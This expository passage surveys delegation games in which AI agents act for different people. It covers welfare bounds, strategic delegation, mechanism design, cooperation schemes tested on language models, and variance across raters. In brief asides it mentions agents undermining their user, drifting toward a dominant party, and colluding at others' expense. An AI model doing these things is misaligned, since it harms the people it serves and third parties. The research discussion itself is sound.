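Theorem 1 combines the measures into an upper bound on welfare regret. Let W* be the highest available welfare, and let hᵢ be the size of human i's rewards before scaling, as mᵢ is for her robot's payoffs. Then

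W* − W ≤ (4κ/N) Σᵢ hᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r*(w₀ − w_ε) + r*(1 − CC)(w* − w₀) + F.

The term with IAᵢ accounts for misaligned robots. To get from a human's regret to her robot's, the proof replaces her scaled reward with the robot's scaled payoff twice, at the outcome the humans would like best and at the one they get. Each replacement can be off by at most κ times the distance between the scaled reward and payoff, where κ converts an overall distance into the largest gap at any single outcome. That distance is 2(1 − IAᵢ), so the two errors total at most 4κ(1 − IAᵢ). The factor hᵢ then gives more weight to humans with more at stake.

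The next two parts are the robots' own regret. The robots could have averaged w*, and the definition of collective capability limits how far they fall short. The part with w₀ − w_ε is the harm from individual mistakes, and the part with 1 − CC is the gain from cooperation that the robots miss. The factor r* converts robot payoffs into human rewards, and can be any number between the smallest and largest of the ratios rᵢ = hᵢ/mᵢ.

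That conversion is exact only if every human's ratio is the same. F corrects for the difference:

F = (1/N) Σᵢ (hᵢ − r*mᵢ)(ūᵢ(s*) − ūᵢ(s)),

where s is what the robots do and s* is what would be best for the humans. F is zero if all the ratios are equal. If the robots all have the same preferences, choosing r* suitably makes it zero as well.

The car example can be checked by hand. It assumes that the cars make no individual mistakes and don't cooperate, and κ is 1 on the simpler scale. For the passengers who prefer different routes, the values of hᵢ are 1 and 3, mᵢ is 3 for both cars, and r* is 2/3.

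| Source of the loss | Passengers who want what the cars want | Passengers who want different routes |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned robots | 0 | 2.33 |
| Individual mistakes | 0 | 0 |
| Failure to cooperate | 1 | 0.67 |
| Unequal ratios (F) | 0 | 0.67 |
| **Bound** | **1** | **3.67** |
| **Actual regret** | **1** | **2.5** |

The bound is exact for the loyal cars and about half as large again as the real loss for the others.

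Collective alignment comes into Theorem 1 only through F, but it also limits how good the best outcome can be. Ideal welfare, w₊, is what the players would average if each could have her favourite outcome at once. It is 6 for the two cars, since each would like the motorway to itself. Sourbut and colleagues prove that

w₊ − w* ≤ (κ/N) Σᵢ mᵢ (1 − CA).

For the cars, the right-hand side is 3 × 2/3 = 2, which equals the gap between 6 and 4. More skill or cooperation cannot close this gap, because the cars are competing for the same road.

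The paper describes the four measures as both necessary and sufficient for good outcomes. "Necessary" here means necessary for a guarantee, since robots with low scores can still do well in a particular game. For example, suppose that each car in the first table cared about both passengers equally, a variation that is not in the paper. A car would then take B whenever it expected the other to take A. If the cars could agree on which of them would take A, the passengers would average 4. The passengers would be better off, even though each car's alignment with its own passenger would fall from 1 to 1/3 on the simpler scale. Each passenger would still prefer a car that cared only about her.

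### Loyal robots with unequal weight

Perfect scores on all four measures guarantee the highest possible W, because everyone then wants the same outcome. When the robots' preferences differ, perfect individual alignment and perfect capability of both kinds guarantee only that the result is Pareto-optimal. Perfectly capable robots reach w*, the highest average of their own payoffs. If each robot ranks outcomes as its human does, any change that helped one human without hurting another would also raise the robots' average, so no such change is possible once they reach w*. But there are usually many Pareto-optimal outcomes, and the one the robots reach may not maximise W.

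This can happen in the earlier example with three options, where tripling Bob's utilities moved the highest total from A to B. Suppose Alice's robot uses her utilities as they are, but Bob's robot uses three times his. Both robots are perfectly aligned and cooperate perfectly, but they choose B, which gives Alice and Bob a total of 11 instead of the 13 they would have gotten from A.

Unless the robots all have the same preferences, guaranteeing the highest W requires the ratios hᵢ/mᵢ to be the same for everyone. That means the robots together must give each human the same relative weight as W does. This is the old problem of choosing units for people's utilities, except that here the robots settle it among themselves. In 100,000 simulated games, including some in which one of four humans had a different ratio from the rest, Sourbut and colleagues found that unequal ratios could reduce the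 humans' welfare even when the robots were perfectly aligned and had no regret of their own.

A machine's choices don't reveal the size of its payoffs, so it may seem odd to assign them one. Sourbut and colleagues reply that the weights can describe how the robots resolve conflicts. If Alice's robot and Bob's robot agree on B when A was available, they are acting as though Bob's rewards counted for more. The weights might come from the humans' instructions or from the rate at which the robots can exchange one good for another, and Sourbut and colleagues note that neither has to be fair. A robot with more to offer in a trade could get its human more weight without being more loyal or skilful than the others.

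Individual alignment can in principle be measured without comparing people, because the scaling removes each person's units. Checking whether the weights are right does require comparing people, so testing each robot against its own user would never reveal a loss caused by wrong weights.

### Tests on random games

Sourbut and colleagues also tested the effect of each measure in randomly generated games with about ten outcomes. They varied one measure from 0 to 1 while holding the others at 0.9, and generated 25 games at each step. In each game, they averaged the humans' welfare over all the outcomes that robots with those capabilities might reach.

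Welfare rose with every measure. They concluded that alignment mattered more than capability in these games, and attributed this to how easy it is to coordinate when there are few outcomes. Collective alignment also limited how high welfare could go, regardless of the other measures. They also cite the gentler slope of the welfare curve as individual alignment increases, which is puzzling because a gentler slope would ordinarily mean that alignment matters less. They may have meant individual capability.

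Further simulations used games with 10, 100 and 1,000 outcomes and held the other measures at values from 0 to 1. The overall pattern was the same, but the bounds were looser in larger games and when the other measures were low.

These results are averages over games with random payoffs, which lack the structure of traffic or bargaining. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the robots are already perfectly aligned with their humans, so improving that alignment can't help, and collective capability makes the difference between 1 and 99. The simulations also leave out strategies that involve chance, such as the coin toss for the two cars, because no existing solver can find every approximate equilibrium in such strategies for games of any size.

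### Why capability is harder to measure

All of this assumes that someone knows the whole game. A regulator or a company would usually have only a record of what the robots did and how well it turned out for everyone. Sourbut and colleagues tested 100 random games of each size, from ten outcomes to 10,000, and found it far easier to estimate alignment than capability from such records.

One can estimate alignment by comparing the robot's payoffs with the human's at only the recorded outcomes, but capability also depends on what the robots could have done instead, which may never appear in the record. For example, if two cars have always taken the motorway, the record doesn't show whether they could have done better by taking different routes.

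Individual and collective capability are also easy to confuse. If the cars average 3.5, they may be good drivers that cooperate only moderately well or worse drivers that cooperate well. Sourbut and colleagues therefore assume that the observer sees the robots both alone and together, and that no payoff is negative. Even then, the method yields only upper limits. The limit on collective capability is the lowest average payoff seen when the robots act together, divided by the highest.

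That limit can be far above the robots' true collective capability. Suppose the cars' average varies between 3 and 4. They can't be relied on for more than the 3 they would get without cooperating, so their collective capability is 0. But the estimate is 3/4 = 0.75, however long the record is, because it measures their success from zero instead of from the equilibrium.

### What the model leaves out

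Sourbut and colleagues assume that each human has exactly one robot and that the humans take no actions themselves, and they list both restrictions as ones to relax in future work. Their model also takes everyone's payoffs as given, whereas the robot in an assistance game has to learn them.

*Post-AGI Economies* (2026) relaxes the restriction to one robot per human. It assigns each AI delegate to the person or other being whose welfare it serves, so one person can have several delegates, and a delegate can pass work to another. It measures the loss as the gap between the delegate's objective and the welfare of whoever is at the start of the chain.

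Long chains of delegation are risky even if each link is well aligned. On the alignment measure of Sourbut and colleagues, the shortfalls can add up, because the distance between the two ends of a chain can be as large as the sum of the distances along it. If Alice's assistant has an alignment of 0.9 with her, hires an agent that has 0.9 with the assistant, and that agent hires another that has 0.9 with it, the last agent's alignment with Alice is only guaranteed to be at least 0.7. Neither paper makes this calculation.

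Having several robots can also help a single human. In *ALIGN* (2026), language-model agents propose answers to one person, who ranks the answers. The paper proves that, for any arrangement with one agent, some arrangement with several agents is at least as good for the person in equilibrium, even if the total number of attempts is the same. But the agents must be alike, and their interests must not conflict with hers. If their interests do conflict, agents may submit answers that undermine what she wants.

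*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) relaxes the assumption that payoffs are known. It examines when someone should delegate to an AI system if she is unsure how aligned and how capable it is. It notes that older economic models of delegation assume she knows her agent's bias, which is unrealistic for AI. It considers only one person at a time, so it doesn't cover cases where the result also depends on whom the other robots serve.

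A more basic objection is that preferences may not stay fixed while robots interact. *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2025) argues that alignment is a continuing social process. In its example, AI agents deliver medical aid after an earthquake on behalf of a charity, two governments and a logistics company. All four parties want the aid to arrive, but the charity wants it to go where the need is greatest, each government wants its own citizens to come first, and the company wants to keep costs down. Carichon and colleagues worry that agents trained to collaborate may drift towards favouring whichever party is dominant.

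The four measures could describe such an operation at any moment. If the charity's agent gradually adopted a government's priorities, collective alignment would rise while the agent's alignment with the charity fell. But the theorem doesn't predict whether this will happen. Carichon and colleagues argue mainly from the social sciences and call for simulations and benchmarks to study how agents behave in groups.

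### Language models that act for different people

Experiments on people who act through machines began before language models, and the results are mixed. The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that people who used a programmed agent acted more fairly in bargaining games and cooperated more in games about contributing to a shared pool. It also cites work in which delegation led to more selfish behaviour and even cheating.

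Language models raise a different question, because a person doesn't program the agent's moves in advance. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) tests agents that bargain over supply contracts for firms with private information. The paper focuses more on whether the agents advance their firms' interests than on whether they bargain like humans. It compares their deals with the equilibrium that economic theory predicts, to separate the value an agent creates from the value it gives to the other side or destroys. In the terms of a delegation game, an agent that accepts a deal worse than no deal has failed individually. If two agents delay a deal that would benefit both firms, they have a cooperation problem too.

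Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) was a test with real users and real goods. In December 2025, the company set up a week-long marketplace in which Claude models traded on behalf of 69 employees, each with a budget of $100. Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. The agents then posted offers, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone. In the version whose deals were honored, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the goods in person.

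The company ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average. Across items that sold more than once, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect.

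People hardly noticed the difference. They rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred what Haiku got them. If they had no real preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time.

These employees volunteered, worked together and had little money at stake, and Anthropic says it didn't make the market especially competitive. All the agents came from one company. A market between strangers' agents might go worse. But Anthropic assigned the models at random, so the price difference is good evidence that a weaker agent can cost its user money.

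Average welfare would not reflect most of that cost. Raising the price of the bike from $38 to $65 moves $27 from the buyer to the seller and leaves their total unchanged. The extra deals may have created value, or Opus may have won sales that Haiku's users would otherwise have made. So a market could have low welfare regret by Sourbut and colleagues' measure and still consistently favour people who can afford a better model. An objective that gave more weight to the worst off would count this as a loss, but the people losing money would be unlikely to report it.

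The marketplace also shows how much the results depend on learning the payoffs. One agent bought its user the same model of snowboard he already owned. It had inferred his taste almost perfectly from a short interview, but it didn't know that he had no use for a second one, and he had no chance to stop the purchase.

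## Incentives when several robots learn and act

In a market, an owner may gain by giving her robot goals that differ from her own, because other robots respond to what it does. Economists call this strategic delegation, and John Vickers studied it in 1985 in firms whose owners hire managers. Such a robot is misaligned by the measures of Sourbut and colleagues, even though its owner chose its goals for her own benefit.

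### Sending a robot with different goals

Suppose two firms sell the same product, and a robot at each firm decides how much to make. If the robots make q₁ and q₂, every unit sells for 1 − q₁ − q₂, and production costs nothing. A robot that maximises its owner's profit makes (1 − q₂)/2 when the other makes q₂. Two such robots each make 1/3, the price is 1/3, and each owner earns 1/9.

Now the first owner adds a bonus of λ per unit to her robot's objective. The bonus exists only inside the robot, so it costs her nothing. Her robot makes more, the other robot cuts back in response, and they settle at (1 + 2λ)/3 and (1 − λ)/3. The price is (1 − λ)/3, so she earns

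(1 + 2λ)(1 − λ)/9.

This is highest when λ is 1/4. Her robot then produces 1/2 and the other produces 1/4, so she earns 1/8 and the other owner earns 1/16.

The second owner can do the same. If each picks the best bonus given the other's, both choose 1/5. Each robot makes 2/5, the price falls to 1/5, and each owner earns 2/25. The table shows the owners' earnings when each can choose only between no bonus and a bonus of 1/5.

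| | Owner 2: no bonus | Owner 2: bonus |
|---|---|---|
| **Owner 1: no bonus** | 0.111, 0.111 | 0.071, 0.124 |
| **Owner 1: bonus** | 0.124, 0.071 | 0.080, 0.080 |

Each owner does better with the bonus whatever the other does, but both would earn more if both robots were faithful. The bonuses benefit buyers: the difference between what the product is worth to them and what they pay rises from 0.222 to 0.320. This gain of 0.098 is larger than the owners' combined loss of 0.062, so disloyal robots reduce welfare if only the owners are counted but increase it if buyers are counted equally.

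The effect also depends on what the robots control. Suppose they set prices for two similar products, and a firm that charges p when its rival charges r sells 1 − p + r/2 units. Faithful robots charge 0.67, and each owner earns 0.444. In equilibrium, each owner now makes her robot less eager to sell by having it count an imaginary cost of 1/11 per unit. Both robots then charge 0.73, so buyers pay more and each owner earns 0.463.

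In the first example, the bonus works only because the other robot reacts to it. If the other robot had to choose its output without knowing about the bonus, the bonus would only make the first owner's robot produce too much. The first owner has to make the bonus visible and hard to withdraw, or rely on the other robot to learn from experience. In *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, the economists Fershtman and Judd argue that people need to consider such effects whenever the profit of an owner and her manager depends on what other rational agents decide.

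### Lying to one's own robot

An owner who can't change her robot's objective may get the same effect by giving it false information. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, study users who each tell a learning agent something about themselves, such as a firm's costs. The agents then play the same game many times. Each agent minimises regret, so in the long run it does about as well as the best single action would have done against what the others actually played. The users are therefore playing a game of their own, where each user's move is what she tells her agent.

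One of their examples is the duopoly above with a production cost of 1/2 per unit. If both firms report this cost honestly, each earns 1/36. If only one firm lies, its best report is 3/8, which earns it 1/32. If both choose their best reports, they report 2/5 and earn 1/50 each. All these profits are a quarter of those in the duopoly above, because the real cost of 1/2 halves both the output and the profit per unit. Understating a cost affects a robot in the same way as a bonus for output.

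In the version with no costs, this lie would be impossible if the agent rejected negative costs. Apart from that case, Kolumbus and Nisan prove that honesty is an equilibrium in this duopoly only if one of the firms would produce nothing when both are honest. Lying doesn't always hurt the users as a group, since in another of their games both end up better off than if they had been honest. In games like matching pennies, where one player wants to match the other's choice and the other wants to differ, each user can gain by lying if the other is honest, but in equilibrium both get what they would have got if both were honest.

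A companion paper, *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (2021), shows that a user can gain by lying to her own agent, even in an auction designed to prevent lying. Two users compete for the same kind of item in repeated auctions. Each tells her agent what the item is worth to her, and the agent can bid any amount up to that value. After each auction, the agent puts more weight on the bids that would have done well. The higher bidder wins and pays the other's bid in a second-price auction, or her own bid in a first-price auction.

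The second-price rule is VCG for a single item, so people who bid for themselves do best by bidding their true values. But suppose agents learn to bid for two users, who report values of 1 and 0.5. The first agent soon learns to bid above 0.5 and always wins. The second agent then earns nothing whatever it bids, so it has no reason to prefer any bid and keeps choosing from the whole range between 0 and 0.5. The average price is therefore about 0.27, well below the 0.5 that two people bidding honestly would produce.

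This gives a user who values the item at 0.4 a reason to exaggerate. If she is honest and the other user reports 0.5, she always loses. If she reports 1, she always wins and gains about 0.13 per auction, even though the other user values the item more.

A first-price auction removes this incentive. If the winning agent settled on a bid below 0.5, the second agent would learn to profit by bidding slightly more, so the price rises to about 0.5. A user who values the item at 0.4 would lose 0.1 per auction by exaggerating enough to win, and a user who values it at 1 can't lower the price by reporting less. Users of these agents are therefore honest in the first-price auction, although it is the second-price auction that makes people honest when they bid for themselves.

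Kolumbus and Nisan prove the first-price result for two agents that rarely repeat bids that have done poorly, provided their behaviour settles down. The result doesn't extend to every kind of first-price auction. When two advertisers compete for two slots on a page, one advertiser exaggerates her value as much as possible and the other understates hers somewhat. The seller's share of the total value then falls to 11%, from 31% when both are honest, and the advertisers keep the rest. The second-price problem may be fixable, since the paper cites earlier work in which agents learned to bid truthfully after a long initial phase of trying bids at random.

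In the assistance game with one human, the human had no reason to mislead a robot that shared her reward. Here each user also wants her agent to do well, but the agent learns only from past results and doesn't foresee how its play will change what the others do. Her lie makes up for this lack of foresight. If an agent could foresee those reactions, its user could tell it the truth and let it play aggressively on its own. That would help the agent learn what she wants, although two such agents might still overproduce.

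### When several designers compete

Someone who designs one rule for everybody can rely on the revelation principle. For any rule and any equilibrium of it, including one in which people exaggerate, the designer can instead ask people for their true preferences, work out what each of them would have done under the original rule, and do it for them. People then have no reason to lie, because a lie would only make the designer play a strategy that the liar could have played under the original rule but chose not to.

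For example, when the three users of the lamp exaggerated, they reported 0, 0 and 1, and the mean was 1/3. A robot could ask for their true favourites of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, exaggerate for all three users, and set the lamp to 1/3. This procedure always picks the median of the three favourites and two phantom votes at 1/3 and 2/3, which is one of Moulin's strategyproof rules.

A single designer therefore needs to consider only rules that ask people for their preferences and make honesty an equilibrium. With several designers, this shortcut can fail, because what someone wants from one company's robot may depend on what another company has offered her. *The Revelation and Delegation Principles in Common Agency Games* (Martimort and Stole, 2001) gives a small example, adapted here to two companies whose robots both serve Alice. Each company can have its robot do A, B or C for her. The table shows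 the payoffs to company 1, company 2 and Alice.

| | Company 2: A | Company 2: B | Company 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Company 1: A** | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 0, 2 | −1, 5, 10 |
| **Company 1: B** | 0, 2, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| **Company 1: C** | 5, −1, 10 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Suppose each company lets Alice choose between B and C. She chooses B from both, and everyone gets 1. If company 2 offered only A, Alice would switch to C at company 1, which would give her 10 and leave company 2 with −1. Company 2 would get 2 if she still chose B at company 1, but she has no reason to. The same holds for company 1, so the availability of C deters both companies from changing their offers, even though Alice never picks it.

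Everyone already knows Alice's preferences in this example, so a rule that only elicits them would reveal nothing new. Each company picks an action. B and B is no longer an equilibrium, because either company would gain by switching to A. C and C is the only pair of actions from which neither company would switch, and it gives everyone 0.

Shops use a similar device when they promise to match any lower price. Customers then tell a shop what its rivals charge, which gives the rivals less reason to cut their prices, so the promise can work against customers.

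Martimort and Stole describe another difficulty. One designer may want people to lie to another, in which case there may be no honest equilibrium. A company that tests its robot alone and finds that users are honest with it can't assume they will stay honest once they also use a rival's robot.

One solution is to let people report what other designers have offered as well as what they want. This seems to lead to an infinite regress, since company 1's rule may depend on company 2's, which may depend on company 1's. Epstein and Peters (1999), in *A Revelation Principle for Competing Mechanisms*, constructed a set of mechanisms that allows for all such dependence and in which the revelation principle holds again. But Martimort and Stole point out that the messages this approach requires are hard to work out in practice.

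Martimort and Stole prove that designers can reach any equilibrium outcome of a given set of messages, however complicated, by the simpler method of offering menus and letting the person choose. Peters (1999), in *Common Agency and the Revelation Principle*, independently reached a similar result. Menus make it easier to find the possible outcomes but don't ensure a good one. In the example, C and C remains an equilibrium when both companies can offer menus.

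Requiring each person to choose a single supplier restores the revelation principle when suppliers compete for only one person, but the principle can still fail when they compete for several (Attar, Campioni and Piaser, 2011, *Competing Mechanisms, Exclusive Clauses and the Revelation Principle*).

### Getting owners to join a common scheme

If all the owners handed their decisions to one shared mechanism, the system would have a single designer again. But some owners may prefer to stay out. Suppose three firms sell the product from the first example. Acting separately, each earns 1/16. If two of them let a common planner choose their output, they earn 1/18 each and the third earns 1/9. If all three join, each earns 1/12. No two firms would start the scheme without the third, and the third would rather stay out if the other two had already joined.

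The firms can fix this by agreeing that the planner takes over only if all three join. A firm that refuses then earns 1/16 instead of 1/12. But the price would rise from 1/4 to 1/2, so buyers would want a regulator to block the agreement.

A mediator also makes its actions depend on who joins. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a prisoner's dilemma in which two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, she gets 3 and the other gets 0. The mediator announces that it will cooperate for both players if both delegate to it, and will defect on behalf of anyone who delegates alone. Delegating is then never worse than defecting, and it gives 2 instead of 1 if the other player also delegates. The mediator has to commit to a plan in advance, but the players only have to trust it and hand over their move.

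Contracts use payments instead. Suppose both players agree that anyone who defects while the other cooperates must pay the other 2. Defecting against a cooperator now yields 1 instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector yields 2 instead of 0, so cooperating is better whatever the other player does. Both players have to sign, and someone has to enforce the payment. Tewolde and colleagues cite a result by Jackson and Wilkie that promises of payment don't produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma if each player makes them alone. Payments also have to be worth about as much to the recipient as to the payer.

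Tewolde and colleagues tested these schemes on six language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash. They told each model to maximise its own points in four games where selfish play harms the group. With mediators and contracts, the models proposed terms, voted on them, and then each decided whether to accept the winning proposal. The researchers also tested repeated games, either with the same partner or with changing partners and each player's record on display. Their scale runs from 0, where everyone defects, to 1, where everyone cooperates. The last column shows the results after a simulated competition in which higher-scoring models became more common.

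| Scheme | Equal mix of models | After competition |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, recent record only | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, with partners' records too | 0.23 | – |
| Repeated play | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Most models were willing to join. In most games, at least one proposal received every player's approval 70% to 90% of the time, and all players accepted the winning contract even more often. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, the two weakest models, often failed to delegate to the winning mediator, which is why contracts did better in the equal mix.

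This is good evidence that capable models can write and accept useful agreements when they know everyone's payoffs and the rules are enforced automatically. The newest models tested are from 2025, and no model had to learn what a human wanted. Refusing every agreement and defecting is still an equilibrium under all these schemes. Tewolde and colleagues warn that the same tools could help agents collude at everyone else's expense, as in the example with three firms.

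### Agreements that nobody has reason to refuse

In the prisoner's dilemma, everyone can predict what will happen without an agreement. When people disagree about what would happen, they may reject a deal that would help them both. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) illustrates this with a version of Chicken in which Alice's robot and Bob's robot each dare or swerve. If only one robot dares, its owner gets 5 and the other owner gets 1. If both swerve, each owner gets 3, and if both dare, each loses 9.

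Suppose Alice and Bob each expect the other's robot to swerve. Each then expects a payoff of 5, so neither would accept a coin toss between the two outcomes worth 5 and 1, which is worth 3 on average. Each also has a reason to claim to expect 5, even if they don't, to get a better deal.

A safe Pareto improvement avoids the argument by replacing the game with one in which every outcome is at least as good for everyone and at least one is better for someone. Bob's robot has a third option, to concede, which gives Alice 8 and Bob nothing. It would never concede by itself, because swerving is always better for Bob. But with payments, conceding lets the two robots do better. They still announce "dare" or "swerve", but the announcements only select one of the actions below, which both owners have promised to carry out.

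| Announcements | Old payoffs | New payoffs | What the robots do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Both dare with probability 5/12; otherwise both swerve |
| Alice's dares, Bob's swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Bob's concedes and Alice pays 3 |
| Alice's swerves, Bob's dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Bob's concedes and Alice pays 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Bob's concedes and Alice pays 4 |

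Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. This rescaling leaves each robot with the same reasons to dare or swerve as before. If the robots make the same choices, nobody can be worse off, whatever Alice and Bob expected. The outcome when both dare has to stay bad, because if it were worth 4 to Alice and Bob each, both robots would always dare. The new game would then amount to a fixed deal worth 4, which someone who expected 5 would refuse.

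In Oesterheld and Conitzer's original version of the idea, owners have their delegates play a game with altered payoffs. As in the duopoly, the owners give their robots goals that differ from their own, but they do it together and both benefit. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) uses renegotiation instead. Each owner submits a program that computes what the usual programs would have done. If the result is wasteful and both owners have submitted such programs, the programs replace it with an outcome that is better for both owners.

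The same reasoning can help someone choose between mechanisms. In an example from *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025), a third party can let Alice and Bob play Chicken or give them $5 each. The better option may depend on how they would play Chicken. But if one game is a safe improvement on another, the third party can choose it without predicting how Alice and Bob would play either game.

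Some games have no improvement of this kind. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that letting players pay each other made such improvements much more common in randomly generated games. If players can also make deals with an outsider, with terms that depend on the announcements, improvements exist in nearly every game in which the players' total payoff can vary.

The main assumption behind safe Pareto improvements is that robots play two games with the same structure in the same way. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states this formally for games without dominated actions. A robot that becomes bolder because the penalty for a collision is now 2 instead of 9 would violate the assumption, and Alice or Bob could end up worse off. *CoopEval* didn't test safe Pareto improvements, so it doesn't show whether language models would satisfy the assumption. Some games also have several improvements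 that divide the gains differently, so the owners may still argue about which one to adopt.

The owners also have to know each other's payoffs to check that every outcome is an improvement. Suppose Bob secretly values the outcome in which Alice's robot dares and his swerves at 4 instead of 1. The new game would give him only 3 for that outcome, so he could lose by joining. If the payments depend on what each owner reports, Bob could also gain by exaggerating, so the agreement would need a rule to keep him honest.

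## How widely outcomes can vary

Two robots playing Chicken can reach more than one equilibrium, so even someone who knows everyone's payoffs may not be able to predict how well the humans will do. Welfare can also vary because different people taught the robots, because one outcome suits some people better than others, or because a language model answers differently each time it runs. All of these can be called "variance", but they have different remedies. In the formulas below, uᵢ is person i's payoff, W is the average of uᵢ over all N people, and W̄ is the mean of W over whatever varies.

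| What varies | Variance |
|---|---|
| The sample of teachers, s | Σₛ P(s)(Wₛ − W̄)² |
| The equilibrium the robots reach, e | Σₑ P(e)(Wₑ − W̄)² |
| The person, under one outcome | (1/N) Σᵢ (uᵢ − W)² |
| The run, over R repeats | (1/(R − 1)) Σᵣ (Wᵣ − W̄)² |

Each formula holds the other three sources fixed. There doesn't seem to be a general theorem that gives the variance of welfare for N humans and M robots. The probabilities in the formulas depend on the game, on how the robots learn and on how the designer picks teachers. A weak bound holds for any N and M. If W always lies between 0 and 1, its variance is at most 1/4, and a system that gives everybody 1 or everybody 0 with equal probability reaches that limit.

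### Who happens to teach the robot

Suppose 60% of the people in a town gain 1 if their robot does A and nothing if it does B, and the other 40% have the opposite preference. A robot that copies one randomly chosen teacher does A with probability 0.6, for an average welfare of 0.6, and B with probability 0.4, for an average of 0.4. Its expected welfare is 0.52, with a variance of

0.6 × (0.6 − 0.52)² + 0.4 × (0.4 − 0.52)² = 0.0096.

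If the robot instead follows the majority of a larger sample, this variance almost disappears.

| Teachers | Chance of A | Expected welfare | Variance across samples | Variance between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.520 | 0.0096 | 0.24 |
| 11 | 75% | 0.551 | 0.0074 | 0.24 |
| 101 | 98% | 0.596 | 0.0008 | 0.24 |

The variance between people stays at 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, because either action gives some people 1 and the rest 0. With one teacher, the two variances add up to 0.2496, which is the variance of what a randomly chosen person gets from a randomly taught robot. 96% of it doesn't depend on who the teacher was, so recruiting more teachers can't reduce that part. To reduce it, the robot would have to treat people differently or find a compromise.

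If a share p of the town prefers A, copying one teacher gives a variance of p(1 − p)(2p − 1)². The variance is zero in an evenly divided town, because both actions are equally good. It peaks at 0.0625 when about 85% of people agree. In that case the robot usually picks the better action, but it occasionally copies someone from the minority and leaves about 85% of the town with nothing.

An average can hide this danger. Distortion, the worst-case ratio used earlier, compares only expected welfare or cost. *Sequential Deliberation for Social Choice* (2017) uses squared distortion, which compares the expected square of the cost with the square of the lowest possible cost, so that rare disasters count for more. Suppose everyone who doesn't get her preferred action bears a cost of 1, and a share f of people disagree with the majority. The squared distortion of copying a random person is then

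(1 − f)²/f + (1 − f).

If f is 1%, the squared distortion is 99, although the expected cost is only 1.98 times the minimum. *Random Dictators with a Random Referee* (2018) proposes a rule in which one random person chooses between the favourites of two others. With two options, this amounts to a majority vote among three random people, and the squared distortion in the example falls to 3.9. A fixed limit on squared distortion also limits ordinary distortion and the spread of costs relative to their mean. But the paper does not settle the exact trade-off between distortion and variance, even for a single collective decision.

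### How much a model depends on its raters

A language model's teachers are mostly its raters. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) describes an early test of how much the choice of raters matters. The researchers drew 10, 20, 50 or 100 people at random from representative British and American samples, and each group picked its favourite among 21 language models. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that gave the whole sample lower average welfare. Even groups of 100 produced noisy rankings of the top ten models. People's preferences also varied widely. In the American sample, the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being someone's first choice in an opening comparison of up to four models.

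That test chose among existing models, but Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) trained new ones from the same data in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*. They used DPO to fine-tune one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on 57,750 comparisons from all 1,394 PRISM raters, and another on 5,737 comparisons from a panel of 145 raters, picked by lottery to match American adults on seven traits, including age, education and religion. GPT-5.2 then judged the models' answers to 3,000 questions about 75 principles from a public consultation. The panel's model beat the model trained on all raters in 61.8% of comparisons (95% confidence interval 60.2% to 63.4%).

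That interval reflects the choice of questions but not the choice of panel, because Sana and colleagues trained on only one panel. They also trained a model on everyone's comparisons, weighted by each rater's chance of selection, so its training objective equals the average objective over all the panels the lottery could have drawn. This model beat the unweighted model only 52.0% of the time, compared with 61.8% for the panel's model. Some of that difference may be due to which panel was drawn, but the panel's model was also trained on each of its comparisons about ten times as often. Shorter training narrowed the gaps between the models slightly but didn't change their ranking. Training on another twenty panels would show how much the choice of panel matters.

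In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany and fine-tuned seven models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. They used GPT-4o mini to score the results. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on White raters' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black raters' ratings. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's.

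The method of handling disagreement made a bigger difference. Using every rating lowered toxicity by 0.242 compared with no fine-tuning, while using only the first rating of each response lowered it by 0.146. The second method resembles copying one teacher, but it also discards about two thirds of the data, so disagreement may not explain the whole gap.

These are differences between chosen groups, not variances across random samples. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) describes a procedure that could measure the variance. It draws questions at random with replacement, then draws raters with replacement from those who rated each question, and repeats the analysis on the new dataset. Applying this to a reward model would require retraining it on every resampled dataset, and no study seems to have done so on a large scale.

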